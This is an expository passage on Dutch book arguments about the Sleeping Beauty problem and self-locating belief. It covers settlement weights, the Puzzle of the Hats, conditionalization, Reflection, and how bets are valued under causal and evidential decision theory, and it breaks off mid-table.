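Each history c has a *settlement weight* k(c), the fraction of a contract that the bookmaker settles when Beauty accepts it there. The same fraction applies to gains and losses, so a contract with a face value of b(c) changes her balance by k(c) × b(c). In the original theorem, k(c) is always 1. The version below allows any positive weights, and is a short extension of the proof rather than a published result.

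Suppose for now that Beauty judges every contract at face value. She accepts on the same condition as before, but her total in a world is now the sum of k(c) × b(c) over its histories. In the bookmaker's list of requirements, only one thing changes: b(c) has coefficient −k(c) in the requirement for its world, where it used to have −1. The rest of the proof stays the same, so there is no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution m over the populated worlds satisfies

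L(i) × q(c|i) = m(w(c)) × k(c)

for every observation i and every history c with that observation, where L(i) is the sum of m(w(c')) × k(c') over the histories that share i. Wherever L(i) is positive, the safe credences are therefore proportional to m(w(c)) × k(c), the weight of the history's world times its settlement weight.

The safe credences depend only on the ratios of the settlement weights within an information set, so they would stay the same if the bookmaker settled every waking bet at a tenth of its face value.

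### Three payment rules

In Sleeping Beauty, suppose the Sunday contract pays in full and Beauty's Sunday credence in Heads is 1/2. Then m(Heads) is 1/2. As before, N(w) is the number of wakings in world w, and N(w, i) is the number of those wakings at which she has observation i.

| Settlement weight | Heads waking | Each Tails waking | Safe credence in Heads on waking | Safe credence in Heads on a known Monday |
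|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/N(w) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/N(w, i) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rows give the credences of the thirder, the single halfer and the double halfer. The last two rules differ only after Beauty learns that it is Monday. Under the rule 1/N(w), a bet then still pays half on Tails, because that world contains two wakings. Under the rule 1/N(w, i), it pays in full, because she learns that it is Monday in only one of those wakings.

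Here is the Dutch book against the double halfer again, with the Tails column recalculated under her own rule.

| | Heads | Tails, paid in full | Tails, paid at 1/N(w, i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking, Monday | +10 | −8 | −4 |
| Known Monday | −11 | +15 | +15 |
| Waking, Tuesday | asleep | −8 | −4 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | +7 |

The sure loss has become a gamble worth $3 on average. But Halpern's book now works against a thirder, because under this rule two half-payments on Tails add up to one full payment.

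Under the single halfer's rule, the double halfer is exploitable. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers her a contract that wins $10 on Heads and loses $8 on Tails. Once she knows it is Monday, he offers her another that loses $11 on Heads and wins $12 on Tails. She accepts both based on their stated payoffs. However, the rule settles the $12 win at $6, so she loses $1 overall on Heads and $2 on Tails.

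A suitable payment rule can make almost any credences safe. Beauty, who had a hunch that it was probably Monday, had credences of 1/3 in the Heads history, 1/2 in Monday-Tails and 1/6 in Tuesday-Tails, and she lost money in both worlds. If the bookmaker instead settles 2/3 of each contract at the Heads waking, all of it on Monday after Tails and 1/3 of it on Tuesday, she loses 67 cents on the same contract if the coin lands Heads and wins 67 cents if it lands Tails. In general, if an agent gives every history some credence, the bookmaker can make her safe by setting k(c) in proportion to q(c|i)/m(w(c)). A Dutch book test with no fixed payment rule therefore rules out only credences that break the rules of probability, provided the agent bets at face value.

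### When Beauty allows for the payment rule

It would be odd for Beauty to bet at face value if she knows that some contracts pay only half. A causal decision theorist who knows the settlement rule multiplies each possible gain b(c) by its settlement weight k(c), and accepts the bet if the sum of q(c|i) × k(c) × b(c) is at least 0, where q(c|i) is her credence in c given i.

The product k(c) × b(c) now appears in both kinds of requirement, and the bookmaker can give it any value by changing b(c). He therefore faces the same problem as in the original theorem, so the same credences are safe whatever the settlement weights are. With a fair coin and a Sunday bet, the safe credences are the thirder's.

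Suppose the bookmaker settles half of Halpern's waking bet, which pays $30 on Tails, at each Tails waking. A thirder who allows for this pays at most $15 and is safe. A halfer who allows for it values the bet at only $10, so she is willing to sell it at that price. Selling it gains her $10 on Heads and loses her $10 at each of the two Tails wakings. These are the payoffs of Hitchcock's waking bet, and combined with his Sunday bet, they cost her $5 whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

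The payment rule determines which odds are safe, but not which credences are safe for a causal decision theorist who takes the rule into account. Her credences still depend on the assumption that she values money equally at every history.

### The Puzzle of the Hats

Settlement weights can also arise when the bettors are different people. *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2010) describes three players who each receive a white or black hat in the dark. A separate fair coin decides the color of each hat. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats but not her own. The players cannot communicate, and each wants the group to make as much money as possible.

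The probability that the hats are not all the same color is 3/4. Whatever the colors are, at least one player sees two matching hats. Whether the hats differ then depends only on the color of her own hat, so her credence that they do falls to 1/2. Before the lights come on, a bookmaker sells the group a single bet for $3 that pays $4 if the hats differ. Afterwards, he offers $2 to buy the bet back from any one player. If a player with credence 1/2 sells, the group has paid $3, received $2 and cancelled the bet, so it has lost $1.

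Suppose every player who sees a matching pair volunteers to sell. If the hats differ, only one player volunteers, and she is certain to sell. If all three match, all three players volunteer and the bookmaker picks one at random, so each has a 1/3 chance of selling. The settlement weights are therefore 1 and 1/3. The safe betting rate would then be (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4, so a player should not sell for less than $3. Bovens and Rabinowicz get the same figure by using Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability that the hats differ given that the sale goes through. But players with that rate would refuse the bookmaker's $2, which contradicts the assumption that they volunteer. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that a rational player's betting rate cannot match her credence of 1/2, and that nobody should sell at $2.

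A blog post with the same title, *The puzzle of the hats*, objects that the paper misdescribes the bet. If all the others who see matching hats volunteer, a player who offers to sell has a 1/2 chance of losing $2, a 1/6 chance of gaining $2 and a 1/3 chance of no deal. A player with credence 1/2 therefore refuses to sell because she expects to lose about 67 cents on average. If the bookmaker traded with every volunteer at both stages, the group would gain $1 when the hats differ and lose $3 when they match, which averages out to zero. The paper and the post agree on what the player should do, but differ on whether her "betting rate" is the rate for the advertised bet or for the one she actually gets.

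Rabinowicz and Bovens find in *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (2009) that the agent should refuse the bet even if she wants only to maximize her own winnings. In *Bets on hats* (2011), they attribute the apparent Dutch book to the betting interpretation of probability, which identifies credences with betting rates.

The bookmaker could raise his offer to $2.67. A player who expects nobody else to sell should then sell. But if she expects the others to sell whenever they see a matching pair, she should hold back, because holding back costs the group nothing if all the hats match and saves it $1.33 if they differ. Bovens and Rabinowicz calculate that each player who sees a matching pair should sell with probability 0.29. The second bet then earns the group about 14 cents on average, whereas it would lose them 33 cents if they always sold. The bookmaker has no guaranteed profit, because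 he can't be sure that anyone will sell.

Bradley and Leitgeb argued that Beauty's odds differ from her credences for a similar reason, but Bovens and Rabinowicz disagree. In Bradley and Leitgeb's hallucination example, some offers are unreal and so have a settlement weight of 0, whereas every offer Beauty receives is real. The coin affects how many bets she makes but not whether the present bet will go through, and a causal decision theorist considers only the present bet. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore hold that her credence and her betting rate are both 1/3.

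Rees gives a different explanation in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. He thinks Beauty's betting odds differ from her credences because she can live through both Tails wakings, one after the other. To show this, he modifies Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil, who learns that a laboratory may contain a brain with exactly his experiences. If the chance that the brain exists is 1/2, Rees gives him credence 1/2 that there is no brain, 1/4 that there is one but he is Dr Evil, and 1/4 that he is the brain. Rees thinks Dr Evil should bet at odds that match these credences, because he can't be both himself and the brain.

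This works only if the two have separate money. If they bet from one account, that account pays twice in the world with the brain, just as Beauty's does on Tails. The bookmaker can then use Hitchcock's bets against the account even if no one person experiences both losses, provided that he can also trade with Dr Evil before the laboratory acts.

### Wealth that multiplies

A shared account doesn't require Beauty to value every dollar equally. Abramowitz considers a Beauty who repeats the experiment many times and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. She stakes a fraction a of her wealth on Tails on Sunday and a fraction b at each waking, always at even odds. After one experiment that lands Heads and one that lands Tails, she has multiplied her wealth by

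(1 − a)(1 − b) × (1 + a)(1 + b)².

In the long run, Heads and Tails come up about equally often, so she does best by making this product as large as possible. She should stake nothing on Sunday and 1/3 of her wealth at each waking, which turns $27 into $32 over the two experiments. To maximize her expected wealth, she would instead stake everything every time, which multiplies her wealth by 8 on Tails but leaves her with nothing after the first Heads.

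The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for choosing stakes that maximize the long-run growth of wealth. At even odds, a bettor should stake a fraction of her wealth equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A stake of 1/3 therefore corresponds to the thirder's credence of 2/3 in Tails. A halfer who follows the rule stakes nothing, because her credence is 1/2, so her wealth never grows.

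Abramowitz then lets the bookmaker choose the stakes, and has Beauty accept a bet only if she expects it to increase her long-run growth. Under this rule, a thirder is safe but a halfer isn't. In one version of his example, the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by 2 on Tails and 0.657 on Heads, and the waking bet multiplies it by 1.5 on Heads and 0.677 on Tails. A halfer accepts both because each pair of numbers has a product greater than 1. She ends with about 98.6% of her original wealth on Heads and 91.7% on Tails, where the waking bet is settled twice.

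The proof of the criterion covers this case too, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The result still depends on full settlement. If the two Tails wakings together multiplied her wealth by 1 + b only once, the best stake would be 0, as the halfer thinks. The best stake also doesn't prove what Beauty believes, since she could work out on Sunday that 1/3 is best and stake that amount even with a credence of 1/2.

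### Credences as a measure of concern

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) questions whether an agent has to value money equally at every history. She argues that when several histories belong to the same world, rationality does not require any particular way of dividing credence among them. For practical purposes, the division only encodes what the agent wants.

Suppose several people in one world have the same observation and therefore make the same bets. John Leslie and Nick Bostrom defend equal credences in such cases by pointing out that most of the people would then win, or that the group would avoid a sure loss. Adlam replies that someone who isn't unusually altruistic has no reason to care about the group's total. An agent could instead aim to maximize

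sum of k(c) × (winnings at c),

where k(c) is now how much she cares about winnings at history c. To do so, she should bet as if her credence in c were k(c) divided by the sum of all the k's. Once she has chosen a goal, no experiment could tell her that other credences would serve it better. Ordinary credences are different in this respect. Someone who has decided to win as much money as possible by betting on the weather still has to find out how often it rains.

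In one of Adlam's examples, researchers make five copies of a sleeper and destroy the original. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number during a year-long coma. On waking, the copies bet on which number they have. If they want to maximize their total winnings, they should all bet on 1, since two of them have it. But if they care about each copy's winnings in proportion to her body mass, and the copy with number 10 is by far the heaviest, they should all bet on 10.

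A less fanciful example involves *Boltzmann brains*, short-lived brains that form by chance out of random matter. Some physical theories imply that Boltzmann brains with experiences exactly like ours greatly outnumber people. Most of them vanish before they could spend any winnings, so Adlam thinks it would be reasonable to give them no weight and always bet on being a person.

Adlam excludes negative weights, because they would lead everyone to accept bets on which they all lose. She also applies the argument to different times in one person's life, so Beauty need not count the two Tails wakings equally just because both are hers. Adlam's formula is a special case of the formula for settlement weights, because m is constant within a single world and cancels, leaving only k.

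A defender of the criterion can reply that a common purse removes the ambiguity, because a dollar lost from it counts the same wherever the loss occurs. The weights are then equal, and so are the safe credences in indistinguishable histories of the same world. Adlam allows that reason may constrain credences between worlds while leaving the division within each world free. For agents with a common purse, the criterion instead fixes the division within each world and leaves m free.

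This reply doesn't cover an agent whose bets aren't settled from a shared pool of money. Extending the verdict to her requires the further premise that credences shouldn't depend on who owns the money, which a Dutch book argument can't establish.

Adlam's argument also doesn't determine how much total weight each world should receive. She sets Sleeping Beauty aside because it mixes uncertainty between worlds with uncertainty within one, but she suggests in a footnote that her view supports double halfing. The betting argument alone doesn't support it. If Beauty cares fully about her winnings at both Tails wakings, Tails has twice the total weight of Heads and she bets like a thirder. To bet like a double halfer, she must care about the two Tails wakings together only as much as she does about the single Heads waking.

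### Total and average concern

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) calculates what Beauty should do under each of these attitudes. His theory doesn't assign probabilities to her being at one waking or another. It uses only the chances of the coin, her preferences and the fact that she decides the same way at both Tails wakings. He assumes that on Sunday she can commit her later selves to a plan, provided they share her preferences and remember the commitment.

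Each time Beauty wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. If she cares about the total gain over all her wakings, the plan to buy is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to 67p. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p. These are the thirder's and the halfer's prices. They are also the safe prices for an agent who bets at face value under settlement weights of 1 and 1/N(w).

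The second price changes if Beauty also includes bystanders in her average. With n bystanders, her highest price is £2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 57p for one bystander and 65p for ten, and approaches 67p as n grows. Armstrong compares this to the way a halfer's credence depends on her choice of reference class.

Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong imagines that Heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal chances, and Tails creates both. The two are exactly alike apart from their names. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the Heads world in which Snow White exists. The coupon is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/4 × x to her, so she pays up to 67p. If she identifies with whoever has her psychology on Heads, she counts both Heads worlds and pays up to 50p. To reach these answers, Armstrong must also assume that agents should decide alike in any two problems with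 the same payoffs and the same links between their decisions. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle.

Dutch books settle the dispute between thirders and halfers for causal decision theorists with a common purse, but Armstrong's examples show that the answer doesn't automatically extend to agents with other concerns. Armstrong himself holds that Dutch books fail to settle the dispute, and he considers this one of the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool for these problems.

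### Caring only about today

Suppose Beauty cares only about the money she makes today. Her losses on Monday and Tuesday are no longer added together, so a Dutch book has to lose her money on every day she might be awake. We can apply the original theorem by treating each day as a separate world. No observation occurs twice in one day, so she is safe if she conditionalizes on what she learns during the day. Thirders, single halfers and someone with a hunch that it is Monday can all meet this condition.

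Double halfers still fail. The bookmaker offers one contract on waking and another when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

| | Monday, Heads | Monday, Tails | Tuesday, Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking | +10 | −13 | −1 |
| On learning that it is Monday | −11 | +12 | no offer |
| Total for the day | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A double halfer expects to gain $1.50 from the first contract and 50 cents from the second, so she accepts both and loses $1 whichever day it is. She can't object that the bookmaker has counted a bet twice, because each day's loss comes only from that day's bets.

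If Beauty cares only about the contract in front of her, even this test no longer applies. A sure loss would then require a contract that loses money in every history she considers possible, and nobody whose credences obey the rules of probability would accept one.

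## Belief change over time and through memory loss

The criterion compares credences at different observations, regardless of which came first. Philosophers more often ask how an agent's beliefs at one time should depend on her earlier beliefs and on what she has learned since. The standard answer is conditionalization, and a well-known Dutch book argument supports it. Sleeping Beauty seems to be a counterexample to that argument, because a thirder's credence in Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she knew she would wake, and yet no bookmaker can exploit her.

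### Beliefs that go out of date

Under conditionalization, an agent who learns E changes her credence in A to her old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E).

The rule never lowers a credence of 1 and never raises a credence of 0. This is reasonable for claims about the world, whose truth value doesn't change, but not for claims about what time it is. Meacham's *Unravelling the Tangled Web* (2010) describes someone watching a clock she knows is accurate. At noon, her credence that it is 12:01 is 0. A minute later the clock shows 12:01, but she can't use the formula to update on this because it would require dividing by zero.

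Meacham's volcano example shows that the trouble isn't limited to claims about the time. Suppose an agent is certain at noon that Mount St. Helens erupts either at noon or at 12:01, and considers the two equally likely. Her credence that it has already erupted is 1/2. At 12:01 that credence should be 1 because time has passed, although she has learned nothing about which minute it was and still considers the two equally likely.

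### The Lewis–Teller result

Lewis's Dutch book in the forecast example is a case of a general result that Teller published. Suppose an agent has credences P now and will soon learn exactly one of the mutually exclusive propositions E₁, …, Eₙ. She has already planned what her credences will be after learning each one. If her planned credence in some A after learning Eᵢ differs from P(A|Eᵢ), a bookmaker can exploit her. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that a bookmaker can't exploit her if she plans to conditionalize.

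Both halves follow from the criterion for histories, which reduces to conditionalization when no observation occurs twice in the same world. Her present observation occurs exactly once in every world, so the witness m must equal P.

The Lewis–Teller result assumes that in each world the agent makes exactly one of the possible later observations, and makes it only once. In Sleeping Beauty, Beauty is certain to make the waking observation, but on Tails she makes it twice, so the result doesn't cover a thirder's case.

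A more general equation shows which predictable changes a bookmaker can exploit. Take an agent who passes the test, and add up her later credences in a claim A about the world, weighting each by the expected number of times she will have that observation. If N(w) is the number of later observations in world w,

sum of M(i) × (credence in A at i) = sum of m(w) × N(w) over the worlds where A is true.

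Beauty expects to wake 3/2 times, so for a thirder and Heads the equation is 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2 × 1. If N(w) is the same in every world, dividing by it shows that m(A) is an average of her later credences in A, so she is exploitable if those are all lower than her present credence or all higher. In Conitzer's two-coin example, Beauty always wakes twice, and the double halfer's predictable drop from 1/2 to 1/3 therefore costs her money. In the original problem, N is 1 on Heads and 2 on Tails, so the equation requires a predictable drop in the credence in Heads.

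### Reflection

Van Fraassen's Reflection principle prohibits predictable changes altogether. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, states it as

P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r,

whenever the agent considers it possible that her later credence in H will be r. Van Fraassen supported it with a Dutch book of its own. Suppose an agent's credence in H, given that she will later have credence r, is some lower number s. The bookmaker buys a bet on H from her at price s, on condition that her credence later becomes r. If it does, he sells the bet back to her at price r. A side bet on whether it will become r spreads the loss over the remaining cases.

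Many philosophers think this argument proves too much. Meacham points out that you can reasonably be confident about who won the card game you just played, even if you know you won't remember in ten years. Briggs concludes that violating Reflection is a kind of self-doubt, whereas violating conditionalization is incoherent. Rescorla objects to the book itself, because the bookmaker has to know the agent's later credence. If the bookmaker wrongly thinks it isn't r, he never sells the bet back, and the agent may make a profit.

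Neither reply explains Beauty's case. She has no reason to distrust her waking credence, and everyone involved can work out that it will be 1/3. Van Fraassen's recipe, applied to Beauty, gives the same payoffs as Halpern's book against thirders. Both fail because she makes the waking bet twice if the coin lands Tails. Like the Lewis–Teller argument, van Fraassen's argument assumes that the later bet takes place only once.

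### Milano's refined state space

Silvia Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that a thirder does conditionalize, and that thirding seems to conflict with conditionalization because a possibility has been left out. Milano's model has four states, one for each combination of coin result and day, including Tuesday after Heads, when Beauty is asleep. Let α be the probability that it is Monday given Heads, and β the probability that it is Monday given Tails.

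| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | α/2 | (1 − α)/2 (asleep) |
| Tails | β/2 | (1 − β)/2 |

Let W be the claim that Beauty is awake today. It is true in every state except Tuesday after Heads, so its prior probability is (1 + α)/2, and conditionalizing on it gives

P(Heads | W) = α/(1 + α).

Milano sets both parameters to 1/2, because the experiment lasts two days either way and Beauty has no reason to favor either day. W then has probability 3/4, and learning W lowers her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3 by ordinary conditionalization. On Sunday Beauty is certain that she will be awake on Monday, but that doesn't make her certain of W.

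A halfer may object that Beauty can never observe herself asleep on Tuesday. Milano replies that people who buy travel insurance give some probability to dying in a crash, although they could never learn that they had died. Another objection is that on Sunday Beauty is certain that today is neither Monday nor Tuesday, so these numbers can't be her Sunday credences. Milano accepts this and treats the numbers as her credences conditional on its being Monday or Tuesday.

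The model also explains why Reflection fails. An agent's current credence needn't match her credence at a later time if she won't know then that the time has come and learning this would change her credence. Both conditions hold for a thirder on Monday, because she doesn't know what day it is and learning it would return her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2.

Lewis's position corresponds to α = 1 and β = 1/2. W is then certain in advance, so a single halfer also conditionalizes, but she is still vulnerable to Hitchcock's Dutch book. Milano answers that the Lewis–Teller result concerns bets at two times, whereas Hitchcock's book includes a third bet if the coin lands Tails. On this view, an agent must conditionalize to avoid Dutch books, but conditionalizing is not enough when the number of bets can vary.

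Milano's diagnosis and the criterion agree on the numbers because the extra sleeping state gives both worlds two days. Dividing each world's probability equally among its days therefore gives every day the same weight, as the counting measure does. But the result depends on which days the model includes. If the researchers sent Beauty home on Monday evening after Heads, one could say that the experiment had only one day on Heads, which makes α equal to 1 and the answer 1/2, even though her wakings and bets would be the same. The criterion doesn't depend on the sleeping state or a principle of indifference. If Beauty can bet on Sunday and on waking, the only safe values are α = β = 1/2.

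### Evidence that overlaps

Conditionalization can also be unsafe when each piece of evidence arrives only once. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an object in a room. The object is either green or blue and either a sphere or a cube, but it is not a blue cube. You will either see its color or feel its shape. A truthful friend who has been inside tells you that you will learn either that it is green or that it is a sphere. Suppose you consider a green sphere, a green cube and a blue sphere equally likely.

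If you conditionalize, your credence that the object is a green sphere rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whether you learn that it is green or that it is spherical. Beforehand, a bookmaker can therefore pay you $2 for a bet that pays $6 if the object is a green sphere. Afterwards, the bookmaker can sell the bet back to you for $3, so you lose $1 whatever happens.

The two pieces of evidence overlap, since a green sphere is both green and spherical, but you can't learn both. The worlds with a green sphere therefore divide into those where you see its color and those where you feel its shape. If these are equally likely, learning "green" leaves a probability of 1/3 for a green cube and 1/6 for a green sphere that you see. After renormalizing, your credence in a green sphere stays at 1/3. Other ways of dividing the green-sphere worlds give other credences that are safe from a Dutch book.

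Matthias Hild recommended a rule like this, on which you conditionalize on the fact that E is your total evidence, not merely on E. Gallow objects that if you learned that fact, then E wasn't your total evidence. Gallow concludes instead that an agent can't both avoid every Dutch book and let her new beliefs depend only on her prior credences and her evidence, because what else she might have learned also matters. In practice, the criterion agrees with Hild's rule, because it assigns credences to observations, and an agent has only one observation at each history, even if the propositions she learns overlap.

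### Indirect Conditionalisation

Schwarz's *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* gives the name *Indirect Conditionalisation* to the most popular way of updating self-locating beliefs. The rule has two steps. When the agent receives evidence E, she

1. conditionalizes on the uncentred part of E, the strongest claim about the world that follows from it, which rules out the worlds where E is true nowhere;
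2. places herself, in each remaining world, at the point where E is true.

Versions of the rule differ mainly in how they treat worlds where E is true more than once, so Schwarz can list both Elga, a thirder, and Halpern, a halfer, among its defenders.

An example from Meacham shows how the rule works. A coin toss decides whether a person stays single (Heads) or splits into two people with the same memories (Tails). After Heads, a second coin decides whether she wakes in a black room or a white one. After Tails, one person wakes in each room. If she finds herself in the black room, the uncentred part of her evidence is that someone in the experiment wakes in a black room, which excludes only Heads-and-white. Her earlier credences were 1/2 in Tails and 1/4 in Heads-and-black, so her credence in Tails rises to 2/3. It also rises to 2/3 if she finds herself in the white room.

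Schwarz's Dutch book concerns three worlds with exactly this structure. The agent considers both contracts fair when the bookmaker offers them.

| | Tails | Heads, black room | Heads, white room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| In a black room | +2 | −4 | – |
| In a white room | +2 | – | −4 |
| Total if one Tails bet counts | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total if both Tails bets count | +1 | −1 | −1 |

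Briggs, however, published a proof in 2010 that no such book exists. As Schwarz reports it, the proof allows bets only on claims about the world. It converts any book against a follower of the rule into a book against an imaginary agent who has no self-locating beliefs and conditionalizes on the uncentred part of each piece of evidence. Teller's theorem rules out any book against such an agent.

The restriction on bets doesn't explain the disagreement, because both of Schwarz's contracts concern only whether the coin landed Tails. He thinks the error is in the conversion. "I am in a black room" and "I am in a white room" can't both be true, but "someone is in a black room" and "someone is in a white room" are both true if the coin landed Tails. The imaginary agent's evidence therefore overlaps, as in Gallow's example, so Teller's theorem doesn't apply to her.

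Schwarz and Briggs also count bets differently. Schwarz counts a loss as sure if it follows whichever world is actual and whichever evidence the agent receives, and he counts one later bet in each case. Briggs's proof uses Teller's setting, in which the uncentred pieces of evidence exclude one another and each world contains one later bet. The proof is correct in that setting, where Indirect Conditionalisation is just ordinary conditionalization followed by a change of place, but Schwarz's example falls outside the setting.

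The verdict there depends on who pays for the later bets. If Beauty wakes in both rooms after Tails, on different days and with her memory erased in between, she pays for both. She gains $1 in total on Tails, and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are a witness for her credences, so the rule is safe in a case that Briggs's proof doesn't cover. But suppose Beauty wakes only in the black room after Tails, and the person in the white room is a stranger with his own money and exactly the experiences she would have there. In a white room, the rule still tells her to give credence 2/3 to Tails. She makes only one later bet in each world and is sure to lose $1. The stranger's history has a settlement weight of 0 for her, but her credences treat that weight as 1.

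### The rule that Schwarz and Meacham defend

Schwarz and Meacham independently proposed a rule that avoids this loss by asking what comes next for the agent, and not what is true somewhere in her world. Let +A be the claim that A will be true at the next point where the agent receives new information. Schwarz states the rule as

P_new(A) = P_old(+A | +E).

Meacham calls this rule *predecessor conditionalization*. At noon, the clock-watcher was certain that when she next looked, it would be 12:01 and the volcano would have erupted, so her credence in both becomes 1 when she looks. The rule also describes how people lose track of time. If she stops watching the clock and has credence 1/2 that her next evidence will arrive at 12:01, her credence that it is 12:01 will be 1/2 when that evidence arrives.

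In the case with the stranger, Beauty knows beforehand that if the coin lands Tails, her own next room will be black. If she wakes in a white room, she is certain that the coin landed Heads and refuses the second contract.

Schwarz claims in *Dynamic rationality* that, "under the usual idealized conditions", an agent is safe from Dutch books over time if and only if she follows this rule. The Lewis–Teller argument shows that this claim requires the agent to have exactly one next point at which information arrives, so that exactly one of the possible claims +E must be true. She must also know what her earlier credences were, have a settled plan for each piece of evidence, and take each bet once. A later bet on A is then equivalent to an earlier bet on +A, and the original proof applies with +A and +E in place of A and E.

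Memory loss breaks these conditions. When Beauty wakes, she doesn't know whether her previous credences were those of Sunday night or Monday night. From Sunday night's credences, the rule would give 1/2 to each Monday history. From Monday night's, it would make her certain that it is Tuesday after Tails. Meacham proposes that an agent who doesn't know her earlier credences should adopt some mixture of the credences the rule would give in each case. Beauty's credences in Monday-Heads, Monday-Tails and Tuesday-Tails must then be x, x and 1 − 2x. This allows 1/3 for each history, but it also allows her to be certain that it is Monday. The Dutch book test is stricter because it requires equal credences in the two Tails histories, which leaves only 1/3 for each history.

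Schwarz applies the same rule but takes it to support halfing. He argues that any change Beauty makes to her beliefs between Sunday and Monday also fixes her beliefs on Tuesday, so on Tails her Sunday state has two successors, as if she had split in two. Meacham distinguishes two ways of extending the rule to such splits. The *local* version divides each world's credence among the successors in that world, which gives the single halfer's credences. The *global* version gives each successor its world's full credence and then rescales, as a thirder does.

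Meacham prefers the local version because of a *Learning Principle*, a weaker relative of Reflection. It requires an agent's present credence in a claim about the world to lie within the range of credences that her rule might give her next. The global version violates it by moving Beauty's credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever happens. The intuition behind the principle is that evidence you were certain to receive can't justify a change of mind. If Beauty's two successors share their money, however, this inevitable change protects her from Hitchcock's book, while the local version leaves her open to it. If they keep separate accounts and care only about their own money, the book no longer produces a combined loss.

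### Forgetting on the way to Shangri-La

Schwarz says that he and Meacham have convinced almost nobody, because most philosophers think that rational beliefs depend only on present evidence, including present memories. Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La example illustrates the dispute. A fair coin determines whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains (Heads) or by the sea (Tails). If you go by the sea, the guardians at the gate replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, you are certain of Heads on the way. Once inside, you have the same memories you would have had if you had come by the sea, so Arntzenius argues that your credence in Heads should fall to 1/2, even though you have forgotten nothing.

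Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that an agent should keep beliefs that her earlier evidence supported, partly because dropping them exposes her to simple Dutch books. In this case, you pay $10 on the mountain path, a price you consider fair, for a ticket that pays $10 on Heads. Inside, you sell it for $5.

If we start before the coin toss, the bets aren't a Dutch book by the criterion, even though you could have foreseen this $5 loss from the mountain path. You have the same observation inside Shangri-La in both worlds, so the bookmaker has to make the same offer in both. On Tails, you never bought the ticket, so you gain the $5 he pays you for a promise that costs you nothing. A witness that gives each world 1/2 fits your credences at every stage. If we start on the mountain path instead, Heads is the only world left, and the only safe credence in Heads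 inside Shangri-La is 1.

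## Evidential decision theory and double counting

So far, the criterion has been applied to agents who follow causal decision theory. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) may have the same credences but accept different bets, so credences alone don't determine whether a bookmaker can exploit an agent.

### Four ways to value the same bet

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, the bookmaker offers her a contract that changes her balance by x if the coin landed Heads and by y if it landed Tails. If she always accepts, she gains x on Heads and 2y on Tails. Before the experiment, the expected value of this policy is x/2 + 2y/2, so it is worth adopting if x + 2y is at least 0.

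When she wakes, a causal decision theorist counts only the present gain, which is x if the coin landed Heads and y if it landed Tails. An evidential decision theorist replaces y with 2y, because if she accepts now and the coin landed Tails, she expects to accept on the other day too.

| Beauty's position | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts if | Highest price for $1 on Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
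| CDT halfer | x/2 + y/2 | x + y ≥ 0 | 1/2 |
| CDT thirder | x/3 + 2y/3 | x + 2y ≥ 0 | 1/3 |
| EDT halfer | x/2 + 2y/2 | x + 2y ≥ 0 | 1/3 |
| EDT thirder | x/3 + 4y/3 | x + 4y ≥ 0 | 1/5 |

The last column shows the highest price p that Beauty will pay for a bet that pays $1 on Heads. Each value comes from substituting x = 1 − p and y = −p into the corresponding condition.

The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer accept exactly the bets that are worth accepting as a policy. The CDT halfer ignores the second Tails waking, while the EDT thirder counts it twice, because the extra waking doubles both her credence in Tails relative to Heads and the amount she expects to gain or lose if the coin landed Tails. The error grows with the number of wakings. If Tails leads to n wakings, and the bet yields x on Heads and y at each Tails waking, an EDT thirder accepts when x + n²y is at least 0, although the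 policy is worth (x + ny)/2. With 100 Tails wakings, she would pay at most 1/10,001 of a dollar for a bet that pays $1 on Heads, even though it is worth buying at any price below 1/101 of a dollar.

Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002 that a halfer loses money to a repeated bet like Hitchcock's only if she follows CDT. He compared Beauty to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. Briggs instead calculates the expected values directly, assuming that Beauty is certain to choose alike at both Tails wakings and that her choice is no evidence about the coin.

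### A Dutch book against EDT thirders

An EDT thirder gives too much weight to Tails, so the bookmaker offers her a bet on Sunday that wins on Heads and a bet when she wakes that wins on Tails.

| | Heads | Tails | EDT thirder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +26 | −25 | +0.50 |
| Waking, each time | −35 | +10 | +1.67 |
| Total | −9 | −5 | |

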